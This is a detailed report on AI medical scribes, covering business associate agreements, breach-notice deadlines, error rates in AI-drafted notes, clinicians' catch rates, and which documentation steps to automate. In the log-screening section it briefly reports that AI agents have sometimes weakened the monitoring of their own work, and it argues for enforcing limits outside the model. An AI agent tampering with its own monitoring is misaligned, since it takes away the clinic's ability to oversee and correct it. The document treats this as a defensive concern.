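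OpenAI's "Modified Retention" includes several settings. Under "Zero Data Retention", OpenAI keeps nothing on the endpoints that support it. Under "Eyes Off", it keeps content in its abuse-monitoring logs but excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under "Safety Retention", it may log content for human review if automated screening flags a possible violation of its policies. OpenAI says customers with a BAA may process PHI under Safety Retention "even if data is retained". A clinic that tells patients its AI vendor keeps no recordings or transcripts should find out which setting applies, especially if its notes describe overdoses or violence, which automated screening might flag.

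OpenAI's July 2026 guide forbids customers from using its services to maintain PHI as part of a designated record set. A doctor who keeps a chart summary in ChatGPT and makes treatment decisions from it may be breaking this rule. It is safer to copy anything that influenced a decision into the EHR and delete the conversation. Google's BAA lets customers decide whether to maintain designated record sets in its services, but makes them responsible for patients' access requests.

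In OpenAI's November 2024 agreement, both parties agree that all the PHI OpenAI receives is the minimum necessary. If a scribe sends a patient's whole chart to write up a sore throat, the customer has already agreed that the whole chart was needed. The agreement also makes the customer responsible for matching each output to the right patient. OpenAI has since revised its terms, so a buyer should check whether the current version still contains these clauses.

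The lists also change quickly. In its March 27, 2026 guide for ordinary Enterprise and Edu accounts, OpenAI told customers not to use Codex, its software-engineering agent, with PHI at all. The July guide allowed Codex on the customer's own computers, under conditions, but still excluded the cloud version. OpenAI's online list now includes Codex in the cloud. These changes could affect an engineer who uses Codex to debug note software on real transcripts. Since the guide is part of the BAA, a customer should get the current version of both before relying on the more permissive online list.

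Anthropic's pages conflict on a similar point. One lists Claude in Microsoft Foundry, a cloud service, among the services the company's BAA covers. Another says the BAA doesn't apply to services bought through a third-party cloud provider. How the customer buys the service may explain the difference, but a hospital that uses Foundry should get written answers from both companies about whether a BAA covers its use before it sends a transcript.

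Coverage can also depend on when the BAA was signed, so two hospitals with the same software and provider could be covered differently. An Anthropic BAA signed before December 2, 2025 covers only the API, and the API feature coverage in Anthropic's current tables applies only to versions accepted after April 1, 2026.

### The "valid BAA" check

Neupane and colleagues include the contract in their formula for access decisions:

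```
Authorize(s, o, a)  ⟺  φᵢ(Aₛ, Aₒ, Aₐ, E) ∧ BAA_valid(API_p)
```

The first part stands for the ordinary conditions on the requester, the data, the action and the circumstances. The new part, `BAA_valid`, is true if the organisation has an active business associate agreement (BAA) with the outside provider *API_p* (the paper's examples are "AWS" and "Azure OpenAI"). If it is false, the system refuses the request even when the doctor is allowed to see the data.

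The check would stop an agent from sending a transcript to a provider that nobody has a contract with, which improves on a policy document that software never reads. But it tests only the provider's name. Suppose a scribe vendor signed Anthropic's BAA in May 2026 and has a HIPAA-ready API organisation.

| Request | `BAA_valid` | What Anthropic's BAA covers |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a note through the Messages API | True | The request |
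| Prepare tomorrow's charts through the Batch API | True | Nothing, and Anthropic blocks the request |
| Draft a note and look up a drug on another company's server | True | The draft, but not the data sent to the other company |
| Draft a note from an ordinary test account with standard retention | True | Nothing |
| Draft a note with Claude bought through Google's cloud | True | Nothing, though the vendor's contract with Google may cover it |

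The formula gives the same answer every time. The Batch API request fails harmlessly, but the requests from the test account and to the outside server go through, and nobody sees an error message.

A better check compares the whole request with a record of what the contract covers:

```
may_send(request):
    c = contract record for this provider and account
    require c is signed and still in force
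    require request.endpoint and request.model are on c's list
    require every feature in the request is on c's list
    require the account's retention setting is one that c accepts
    for each outside server the request may contact:
        require a contract record for that server
    require someone has checked c's list in the past 30 days

if any "require" fails: do not send, and tell the clinician
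```

The line about the 30 days responds to episodes like the one with Codex. The interval is a judgement, and a vendor could shorten it by having a program watch the provider's page for changes, though a person would still have to read them.

The record also has to show when a contract ends suddenly. Under its guide, OpenAI can suspend a customer's Modified Retention and terminate the BAA on notice if it suspects misuse, and the customer must then stop sending PHI. If the vendor tracks contracts in a spreadsheet that someone updates weekly, the agent could keep sending transcripts for days. When the record changes to "ended", the agent should stop drafting and the doctor should write the note by hand.

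Even this version works only for requests that the party running it can see. The clinic can check that recordings go to its scribe vendor, but not that the vendor passes them only to companies with BAAs. If the vendor adds a transcription firm without telling the clinic, the clinic's checks will all still pass. The clinic can require the vendor to announce new subcontractors in advance and to run the same kind of check on the vendor's servers, but the clinic's own software can't replace either measure.

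### How soon a vendor must report a breach

Under 45 CFR 164.410, a business associate that discovers a breach of unsecured PHI must notify the covered entity without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 calendar days after discovery. A breach counts as discovered on the first day the business associate knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. A subcontractor notifies the business associate that hired it. The covered entity then has its own 60-day limit for notifying the patients.

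These limits can add up. Suppose the model provider discovers on day 0 that someone has stolen stored transcripts.

| Notice | Latest day |
|---|---|
| Model provider tells the scribe vendor | 60 |
| Scribe vendor tells the clinic | 120 |
| Clinic tells the patient | 180 |

A patient might therefore wait six months to learn of a breach. But each company must avoid unreasonable delay, so using the full 60 days to forward an email would probably break the rule. The wait is also shorter if a vendor is legally the clinic's agent, because the clinic's 60 days then start when the vendor discovers the breach, even if the vendor tells nobody. Whether a vendor is an agent depends largely on how much control the clinic has over the vendor's work.

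A contract can set a shorter limit for breach notice, and a clinic should ask for one measured in days. Google's BAA and OpenAI's 2024 agreement require prompt notice but set no specific deadline. A scribe vendor that relies on such a provider can promise to notify the clinic within 24 hours of learning about a breach, but not within 24 hours of the breach occurring at the provider.

Encryption can remove the duty to report. If a thief copies encrypted recordings from the cloud host without the key, and the encryption meets the standard in HHS's guidance, the host doesn't have to notify its customer. This exemption helps more with stored data than with the model, which normally has to process the transcript in readable form. It would not cover a theft from the provider's prompt logs if those logs were readable or the thief also obtained the key.

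### Vendors' own liability

Business associates have been directly liable for certain HIPAA violations since the HITECH Act of 2009, according to Stinson's *HHS Publishes New Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing*. HHS can fine a scribe vendor or a model provider directly. The vendor's direct duties include complying with the Security Rule, using PHI only as its BAA and the Privacy Rule allow, and reporting breaches.

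The clinic still has its own liability, and whoever makes a configuration mistake is likely to be held responsible for it. HHS says a cloud provider isn't responsible for failures attributable solely to its customer. If a scribe vendor sends transcripts through a feature that the model provider's terms exclude, HHS would probably look first at the scribe vendor, then at whether the clinic had made reasonable inquiries.

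HIPAA liability also doesn't cover the mistake in the penicillin note, since a vendor can protect a transcript perfectly and still draft a false allergy line from it. OpenAI's 2024 agreement disclaims responsibility for the accuracy of information used in health care. It also limits OpenAI's total liability under the agreement to the greater of $1 million or three times what the customer paid over the previous year. That limit binds OpenAI's customer, typically the scribe vendor, but not HHS or the patient. If a clinic sues the vendor over a breach at the model provider, the vendor may be able to recover only part of the cost from the provider, so the clinic should check the vendor's insurance before signing.

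### Vendor duties in the 2025 proposal

The current Security Rule requires a contract with each vendor but no regular proof that the vendor complies. Under pending amendments, which HHS doesn't expect to finalise before July 2027, a covered entity would have to obtain written verification at least once every 12 months that each business associate had put the required technical safeguards in place. The verification would include an analysis by someone with cybersecurity expertise and a certification by someone with authority to act for the vendor. Business associates would have to obtain the same verification from their subcontractors, in principle including the model provider.

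The proposal would also require a business associate to notify its customer within 24 hours of activating its contingency plan, the procedure for emergencies such as a ransomware attack or a long outage. This requirement is separate from breach notification, so a stolen transcript that caused no outage wouldn't necessarily trigger it. A clinic would mainly use the notice to know when to stop waiting for drafts and start writing notes by hand.

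These duties are not yet binding, but a clinic can write them into its next contract. The annual verification would mainly help by showing how the vendor protects its servers and staff accounts, which the clinic cannot observe itself. It could miss changes to a note agent, because a vendor could pass in January and switch to an excluded endpoint in February.

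## How many errors clinicians catch on review

Even when the business associate agreements are valid and no note can enter the record without approval, a doctor's signature proves only that the doctor approved the text, not that they reviewed it well.

The most useful number would be the catch rate, the share of a draft's errors that clinicians correct before they sign. Researchers rarely measure it because they would have to know every error in the draft. Far more studies count the errors in drafts or the words that clinicians change.

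### Errors in the drafts

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 ways of producing notes from mock primary care consultations, mostly with GPT-4. Two doctors compared each of 450 notes with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. A *hallucination* was a sentence in the note that the transcript didn't support. An *omission* was a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note left out. Either was *major* if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

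The hallucination rate is 1.47 percent of sentences in the notes, and the omission rate is 3.45 percent of sentences in the transcripts. Because these percentages have different denominators, the two kinds of error are easier to compare per note.

| Type of error | Total | Per note | Major | Major, per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 191 | 0.42 | 84 | 0.19 |
| Omission | 1,712 | 3.80 | 286 | 0.64 |

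Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major (44 percent against 17 percent), but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. About 30 percent of the hallucinations reversed a fact, for example by dropping a "not".

These averages combine good and bad methods. One method produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions in 25 notes, while another produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. The researchers worked for Tortus AI, and some of the prompts came from the company's product.

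Several of the later prompts contained the line "Always document if drug allergies are present or not". That instruction could encourage the penicillin error, because a model required to state the allergy status may insert the stock phrase when nobody mentioned allergies. The same prompts also included an instruction to write "[NOT MENTIONED]" for missing information, which is much safer.

The best evidence on a deployed scribe comes from UC Davis Health, where 31 physicians tried one for two months in 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports the physicians' own ratings of 356 drafts. The physicians found omissions in 18 percent of the drafts, hallucinations in 11.5 percent, and "accidental inclusions" in 9.3 percent. Accidental inclusions are things someone said that the scribe got wrong or attributed to the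 wrong person. For example, one draft attributed a spouse's anxiety medication to the patient.

Most of these errors were mild, and 68 percent of the drafts had no reported problem. But 19 drafts (5.3 percent) contained an error that the physician rated at one of the survey's top two severity levels. One of the worst-rated errors was an instruction to the patient to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, much like the "Continue tacrolimus" in Yazdany's case. The true rates are probably higher, since the physicians could report only the errors they noticed. They had also volunteered to try the scribe early.

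### How the counting standard changes the rate

For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. They used an AI model to propose possible errors in the resulting 565 notes, then a panel of two models to try to refute each one that seemed important. The 618 findings that survived affected 31.3 percent of the notes. A physician on the research team checked a sample of 21 findings and upheld 20, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample.

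The failures clustered in allergy and medication information, so the penicillin error is a common type. Two of the three scribes also added physical examinations to the notes of telephone calls. None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which would have supplied some of the names and dates they invented. Without those two classes of error, the rate falls to 24.8 percent.

The rate also depends heavily on what the reviewer counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model the same evidence with a more lenient instruction, the share of proposed errors it accepted rose from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. Depending on the standard, between 28 and 97 percent of the sampled notes contained a failure. The headline figure uses the strict standard, which probably undercounts failures. The team's physician reviewed nine proposed errors that the panel had rated important but rejected,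 and judged all nine to be real failures.

A buyer therefore learns little from "a 6 percent error rate" without knowing who counted the errors and how. Differences in method may also explain why studies disagree about omissions. Omissions made up 23.1 percent of the errors in this audit. Fox and colleagues report that in Biro (2025), a test of two commercial scribes on scripted visits, they made up 83 percent of one product's errors and 54 percent of the other's. The results are close when counted by note, with the audit finding an omission in 15.4 percent of notes and the UC Davis physicians finding one in 18 percent. A clinic could reasonably expect about one draft in six to lack something important.

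The evidence on chart summaries is weaker. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, cites hallucination rates from 1.47 to 61.6 percent. It also cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

### What doctors change, and what gets past them

At UC Davis, the scribe's vendor measured how much of each draft the physicians changed. The median was 9.0 percent of the words, and physicians made no edits to 14.9 percent of the 960 notes with usable data. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent.

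About two thirds of the drafts that physicians rated had no reported problem, so an unedited note is not proof of careless review. Physicians also edited many notes that contained no error, presumably for style. A doctor who changes 2 percent of the words may have fixed the one dangerous line or missed it. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that editing varies by note section and specialty as well as by person, so comparing how much two doctors edit can also mislead.

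Surveys also leave out the errors that clinicians overlook, since respondents can report only the ones they found. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 44 percent of the 141 current users said they found errors in 10 to 30 percent of their AI-drafted documentation.

Researchers can measure how many errors clinicians catch by inserting known mistakes into drafts, asking clinicians to review them and counting the mistakes that remain. In 2025, Biro led such an experiment on AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors. This is surprising because most writers on AI scribes expect people to overlook omissions more often. Both rates could be low, so the result doesn't show that the physicians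 did well.

How far that result applies to notes is also uncertain. In both tasks, a busy clinician must approve fluent text written by software. But a reply is usually short, and the patient's question shows the doctor what the answer should cover. A visit note is longer, and nothing on the screen lists what it should contain unless the doctor opens the transcript. However, the doctor was at the visit and may remember the hives.

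Doctors can also discard a drafted reply to a patient more easily than a drafted note, because they can type two sentences instead or send nothing. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4 percent of their AI-drafted replies. A visit needs a note, so clinicians are more tempted to accept a mediocre one.

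Doctors can do well at finding errors when they know to look for them. Medical error detection is now a standard test for language models, and *MEDEC* (2024) provides a public set of clinical notes for it. When *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) compared models with physicians on this kind of task, the physicians consistently flagged subtle inconsistencies of cause and effect that the models often overlooked. But a physician in such a test has no patients waiting and knows that some notes are wrong. The results suggest what careful review can achieve, and clinicians may catch far fewer errors when they have thirty drafts to review at the end of the day.

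*For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider health care, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent, or about 12 percent of the original rate. Review probably catches a smaller share of errors in AI scribes' drafts, because doctors who dictate have already composed the sentences and can recognise a wrong word, whereas the sentences in a scribe's draft are new to them.

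### What the scribe trials measured

Randomised trials could have measured how many errors reach signed notes. The main ones so far concentrated on time and burnout.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), published in *NEJM AI*, reports a two-month trial at UCLA, led by Paul Lukac, that began in November 2024. The trial randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use Nabla, or write notes as usual. Compared with the control group, Nabla reduced the time physicians spent in each note by 9.5 percent. DAX's reduction of 1.7 percent could easily have been due to chance.

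UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the average time per note fell by 41 seconds in the Nabla group and 18 seconds in the control group, a difference of only 23 seconds. But physicians used Nabla in only 29.5 percent of their visits. If the whole difference came from those visits, Nabla saved about 78 seconds per visit.

The trial's evidence on errors comes from a survey. On average, physicians said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and the most common kinds were omissions and wrong pronouns. They reported one mild safety event. Nobody compared a sample of signed notes with what happened in the visits, so the trial can't show whether the notes became more or less accurate.

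A clinician who signed drafts without reading them would have the lowest "time in note" in the trial. Some of the 23 seconds saved may therefore come from less checking rather than less typing, and the published averages don't show how much.

At the University of Wisconsin, 66 clinicians started using Abridge's scribe in three randomly ordered waves. Afshar and Baumann (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that, excluding extreme values, it saved about 20 minutes (0.34 hours) of note-writing in an eight-hour day. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review that summarises the trial, reports that the clinicians' burnout score fell by 0.44 points, while the rise in professional fulfilment was not statistically significant.

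The Wisconsin team used a language model to score 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness, which covered major omissions. Fox and colleagues found that language models are poor at noticing what a note leaves out, so the thoroughness score is somewhat suspect. Afshar and Baumann also warn that the vendor can change the scribe at any time without notice, so a good score in week 2 may not describe the software in week 15.

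Other evidence on time is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* cites a randomised crossover trial, in which clinicians tried two scribes in turn, that found less burnout and shorter note times. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* describes a larger, non-randomised comparison of more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians, in which scribe use was linked to a modest reduction in documentation time. The emergency medicine review describes a small emergency department pilot in which physicians spent longer in the notes with an AI scribe than with a human one (4.3 minutes against 1.8 for adult patients). *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pooled the studies of documentation time and found a plausible range from a large reduction to a moderate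 increase.

### Why clinicians miss errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on AI scribes, identifies clinician review as the central safeguard in that guidance and argues that automation bias makes it unstable. For example, Manitoba's medical regulator requires doctors to "verify and validate" AI-generated content before it enters the record, and the original Texas bill would have imposed a similar requirement. Such rules oblige doctors to review the content but can't keep them attentive when they are tired.

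As drafting software improves, doctors may find it harder to keep reviewing its notes carefully. At the UC Davis rate, a doctor would read about nineteen drafts for each one with a serious error. After a week of harmless drafts, skimming feels reasonable, and it usually has no visible consequences.

Errors in AI-drafted notes can be hard to spot because they are written in correct medical prose, while a human typist's mistakes often look like mistakes. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI at Columbia University's nursing school, told Federal Practitioner that AI scribes "tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding language", which can hide omissions. A clinician named Andrews told TechTarget about a patient who said, "I guess I could try to eat more meat for protein," and was recorded by the scribe as a vegetarian. A clinician who had forgotten the remark would have no reason to question the note.

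An omission leaves no wrong sentence to question, so a doctor has to remember a patient's fall to notice that the note doesn't mention it. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* makes the same point about shifts in emphasis, which can make a note misleading even when each statement in it is defensible. Biro's message experiment is evidence against the idea that people always do worse at catching omissions than wrong statements, but it remains plausible that they do worse in long notes.

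Memories of similar visits fade quickly. The UC Davis physicians rated their drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter of the ratings came more than 21 hours after it. These times are for the study's survey, not for signing notes, but a doctor who leaves notes until evening faces a similar delay. After seeing thirty patients, that doctor may not remember whether "no known drug allergies" is correct for a particular one.

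Doctors also can't catch an error from memory if they never heard the right information. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on staged visits with 20 interpreter errors. The scribes carried 11 and 12 of them into the notes. Ten of the 20 were mistranslations of what the patient said, and the scribes repeated 8 and 10 of those. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would remember the interpreter's version and find that the note matched it.

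Time pressure makes errors harder to catch. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that pace, editing thirty notes a day would take two and a quarter hours. The UCLA physicians in the Nabla group spent an average of 3 minutes 49 seconds in total on each note, including notes they wrote without the scribe.

### Notes that clinicians write themselves

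Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. In their own comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the AI's but fewer omissions.

Closer checking finds many more problems. To build a test for software, Fox and colleagues had AI models compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts. All 98 had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In one note, "I think you've got a little contusion" was recorded as a definite diagnosis. These figures don't show that human notes are worse than the AI notes in the same team's audit, because the audit set a much higher bar for what counted as an error. A doctor may also leave out a remark because it has no clinical importance.

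Direct comparisons mostly favour notes written by people. In a study led by the Veterans Health Administration and described by NEJM Clinician, 11 AI scribes and several clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five simulated visits. Raters scored the notes without knowing which were AI-written. HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* reports that the AI notes scored lower in all five cases, with the largest deficit in thoroughness. For a visit about back pain, the average score was 20.3 for AI and 43.8 for humans. However, the clinicians were writing from a recording for a study, whereas doctors ordinarily write from memory between patients.

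In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, clinical raters gave AI summaries 4.52 out of 5 for correctness and physicians' summaries 4.90. For patient safety, the scores were 4.06 and 4.50.

A clinic needs to know how notes that doctors write unaided compare with AI drafts that doctors have reviewed and signed, but most of these studies examined the AI's text before anyone corrected it. Signed AI notes could be more accurate than the notes they replace if doctors catch most of the errors. If they catch few, the record will contain the AI's errors instead of the doctors' own, and the AI's may be harder to spot.

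### A year of notes

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the catch rate:

`errors per note × share missed × notes per year = errors that reach the record`

The table uses a hypothetical doctor who signs 30 AI-drafted notes a day on 250 days a year, or 7,500 notes a year. The UC Davis physicians reported 142 errors in 356 drafts, or about 0.40 per note. They rated 23 of those errors in the top two severity levels, or about 0.065 per note. The table's shares of errors missed are also assumptions.

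| Share missed (assumed) | All errors reaching the record | Serious errors reaching the record |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 300 | About 50 |
| 30% | About 900 | About 145 |
| 60% | About 1,800 | About 290 |

The dictation figure, 12 percent, would put this doctor near the top row. Even there, almost one serious error a week would get through.

The starting rate is as uncertain as the share missed. It comes from one scribe in 2024 and counts only errors that physicians noticed. At the rate Asgari and colleagues found, 0.82 major errors per note, the doctor would start with about 6,200 major errors a year, compared with about 485 serious ones here. Much of that gap comes from definitions, since Asgari and colleagues count any error that "could change treatment" as major, while the count here includes only errors with the top severity rating. Neither total is a reliable forecast for a clinic,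 but the calculation shows that missing a small share of errors still leaves errors in a large number of notes.

Errors that clinicians miss can also spread into later summaries. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested this by adding AI-written content, including tentative diagnoses that the evidence didn't support, to old hospital records. When other language models summarised the records, they repeated the unsupported diagnoses, and standard quality measures didn't detect them. Because the added content was synthetic, the experiment shows that errors can spread this way but not how often they do.

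### Aids for the reviewer

The most obvious aid is a link from each sentence of the draft to the part of the transcript that supports it. Asgari and colleagues' reviewers had something similar. When they checked a passage in the note, the software highlighted the closest matching sentences in the transcript. They could also start from a passage in the transcript to look for content missing from the note. All the reviewers had this help, so the study can't show how many errors they would have caught without it.

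Links from statements in the note to their sources in the transcript help doctors catch invented statements. If "no known drug allergies" has no source sentence, the missing link warns the doctor that it may be invented. These links help much less with omissions, because a statement missing from the note has no link. To catch omissions, the doctor needs to see the transcript's important statements and where each one appears in the note, if it does. Neither kind of link exposes an error in the transcript itself.

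Software can also check a draft for errors before the doctor opens it. Fox and colleagues tested this with 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error. They tried eight designs of an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads the transcript and the note and looks for problems. When the error was an added or altered statement, the judges scored the flawed note below the correct one in 79 to 94 percent of pairs. When it was an omission, they did so in only 50 to 63 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

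The judges did better with a list than with the open question "is anything missing?" The software first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked the note for each one. One version flagged 36.9 percent of the notes that had omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of complete notes. A more cautious version caught 24.6 percent, with 2.7 percent false alarms, and named the missing fact. Both had trouble when the note mentioned the fact elsewhere, for example when an examination finding was missing from its own section but appeared in the diagnosis.

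If the first version performed as well in the clinic as it did in testing, and 15 percent of the doctor's 7,500 drafts had an omission, it would correctly flag about 415 notes a year and wrongly flag about 395. The doctor could check these flags, roughly three a day, but some 710 incomplete notes would pass without a warning. Real performance may be worse, because the alarm thresholds that worked on the test notes didn't work on notes from commercial scribes.

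The same change of question might help human reviewers. The signing screen could ask the doctor about a few high-risk fields, such as allergies, medication changes and the plan, instead of asking them to confirm that the note is complete. Fox and colleagues' audit supports starting with allergies and medications, where the scribes' failures clustered. For allergies, the screen could hide the draft's line, ask the doctor to enter what the patient said, and then show any difference. This would be a stronger check than a box labelled "allergies reviewed", which doctors would soon tick by reflex. In the penicillin case, a doctor who remembered the hives would type them and see the conflict with the draft.

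If the question took ten seconds per note, it would use up nearly half of the 23 seconds that Nabla saved in the UCLA trial. Neither that trial nor the Wisconsin one tested forced checks, transcript links or highlighted changes, so a clinic that adds them is relying more on reasoning than on measured results. If the software highlights three doubtful lines, the doctor may read only those and miss a false allergy line elsewhere in the note.

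A clinic can measure its own catch rate by setting up invented patients in a test copy of the EHR, giving doctors short recorded visits and drafts with planted errors, and counting the errors that remain after signing. The doctors should know that the clinic runs such tests, and the drafts must never enter real charts. Small tests give only rough estimates. If doctors catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 48 to 85 percent, while catching 140 of 200 would narrow the range to about 63 to 76 percent. Because doctors are likely to read more carefully in a test, the clinic should also compare some ordinary signed notes with their recordings before it deletes the audio.

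## Which steps can be automated

A doctor with thirty drafts to sign has limited attention, so a clinic should reserve it for the steps that software can't take over. The clinic can identify these steps by checking whether the law requires a particular person to do the step, whether someone can undo it, and whether anyone would notice an error.

| Step | Does the law need a particular person? | Can someone undo it? | Would anyone notice an error? | Who should do it |
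|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | No | Yes, until the clinician signs | Sometimes, at review | Software |
| Checking the draft against the transcript | No | Yes | False alarms yes, missed errors no | Software, as an aid to the clinician |
| Choosing billing codes | No, but the practice answers for the claim | Easily, until the claim goes out | Often only in an audit | Software suggests, a person approves |
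| Routing | No | Yes, inside the clinic | Usually, if a timer tracks unopened items | Software |
| Filing a signed note | No | Only by addendum | Yes, by comparing the texts | Software |
| Screening the log | No | Yes, while the log exists | False alarms yes, missed events no | Software, with a person to investigate |
| Signing | Yes, in hospitals and in practice for Medicare payment | Only by addendum | Often not | The responsible clinician |
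| Judging whether a breach occurred | The organisation must decide and prove its case | Only until the deadline for notice | Probably not, if the answer is a wrong "no" | A person, using facts that software gathers |

A clinic can automate the filing of signed notes, even though filing is hard to undo because the original text stays in the record under any addendum. The clinician has already approved the note, and the gate can compare the stored text with the signed text character by character.

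Fact-checking software can usefully add warnings to a doctor's review, but the absence of warnings is a poor reason to shorten that review. The doctor can dismiss a false alarm, but when the software misses an error, the doctor sees a draft with no warnings.

Coding software should work from the signed note. Otherwise it might assign a code for an examination the AI invented before the doctor can delete it from the draft. A biller can change the code easily until the claim goes out. After that, the practice has to correct the claim or repay the money, and it may have to explain why nobody checked.

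Routing means sending each draft, message or result to the right person. If software puts Dr. Lee's draft in a colleague's queue, the colleague will probably notice, but Dr. Lee may not realize it is missing. A timer that reports unopened drafts solves this problem. Messages that leave the clinic need more care, because the clinic can't undo the disclosure once a stranger has read a note.

Log screening suits software because no person could read every line. Someone should investigate the alerts and also read a few random entries that raised none, so the clinic can learn what the screening misses. The note agent should have no control over the log or the screening program. AI developers reported in 2026 that agents had sometimes weakened the monitoring of their own work, which is a good reason to enforce these limits outside the model.

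Software can help least with deciding whether a breach occurred. Under the Breach Notification Rule, a disclosure that the Privacy Rule doesn't permit generally counts as a breach unless the organisation can demonstrate a low probability that the information was compromised. It has to weigh at least four factors: what the information was, who received it, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk. A log can show that someone opened a misdirected note, but not whether the recipient will keep a promise to delete it. If the organisation wrongly decides that no breach occurred, the mistake is likely to stay hidden because the patient is never notified.

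Signing does badly on all three tests. But it interrupts a doctor thirty times a day, so some clinics will be tempted to drop it for routine notes.

### The case for filing some notes unsigned

In one possible arrangement, a clinic's AI agent files notes from simple visits, such as blood pressure checks, without individual sign-off, and experts audit a sample afterwards. Few people seem to advocate this openly for visit notes, but there are serious reasons for it.

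Robert Wachter, chair of the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), doubts that reviewing every note will catch the errors that remain. In Shryock's *Your AI scribe is saving you time* (2026), a feature in the trade magazine *Medical Economics*, he asks whether a doctor who has just seen 49 perfect notes would be fully attentive to the fiftieth, and says, "If I'm human, the answer is no." About 70 percent of UCSF's physicians use an AI scribe, and UCSF has no technical way to confirm that they read a note before signing it. If physicians already sign some notes without reading them, dropping those signatures would remove little protection against errors.

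The doctor who signs the note is usually the only person besides the patient who remembers the visit. An auditor who opens it three weeks later has at most a recording. *AI scribe tools are missing essential non-verbal cues*, from Medical Protection, which indemnifies British doctors, describes evidence that an audio recording can't capture. For example, a patient may wince while saying that a knee is fine. The evidence on review suggests that doctors miss some errors, though the share is unknown, but even a doctor who skims the note may notice a line that contradicts a fresh memory.

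Another argument for automation is that models keep improving. A clinic might expect next year's AI scribe to make half as many errors, and it could add a second model to catch some of the rest. But the two models may make the same mistakes. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test visit from Fox and colleagues' audit in which a clinician suggested a thumb spica (a rigid splint), then decided on a wrist brace. The scribe recorded the spica as applied. A checking model that searches the transcript for support will find the word "spica", and if it also misses the change of mind, it will approve the line.

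Better models also leave reviewers with errors that are harder to spot. "Errors that look right get signed," Sarah Matt, a practising physician, told *Medical Economics*. This weakens the case for relying on review, but also the case for filing notes without a clinician's signature, because auditors will often miss the same errors that doctors miss.

The case for dropping review to save time is stronger than the published savings suggest, because those savings already exclude the time doctors spend reviewing drafts. Shryock cites a JAMA study of 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems, in which those who adopted AI scribes saved about 16 minutes of documentation per eight scheduled patient hours. In a flash poll of 103 physicians at a webinar held with a scribe vendor, 42 percent said a scribe saved them no time on a typical day. If a doctor spends one minute reading each of thirty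 drafts, dropping the review would free another half hour and almost triple the 16 minutes saved.

Medicare's signature requirements make it harder to save that half hour, both for hospitals and for practices that bill the program. A cash-only practice would face fewer obstacles, though state law might still impose some. Harvey Castro, a physician and consultant, would require human approval even where the law doesn't. *AI in clinical documentation* (Castro, 2026) proposes that no AI-generated clinical recommendation should carry authority without explicit, documented human attestation, because software can't hold a licence, carry malpractice insurance or testify in court.

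Reviewers could check a sample of notes, as factories do with their products. An expert who carefully checks one note in ten will find more errors per note checked than a tired doctor who skims all ten, but nobody will read the other nine.

At the UC Davis rate, the 7,500 drafts that the hypothetical doctor signs each year would contain about 485 serious errors. If the doctor reviews them carelessly and misses 60 percent of these errors, about 290 reach the record. If the clinic instead replaces this review with an audit of 10 percent of the notes, and the auditor catches 95 percent of the serious errors in that sample, the audit removes about 46 and leaves about 440. Even the careless review therefore leaves fewer serious errors in the record, unless the clinic uses the audit's findings to cut the scribe's error rate by about a third.

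Auditing a sample of notes may not take less time than reviewing every draft, because checking a note properly means listening to the visit. At 15 minutes each, auditing 750 notes would take about 188 hours, while reviewing all 7,500 drafts for one minute each would take 125 hours.

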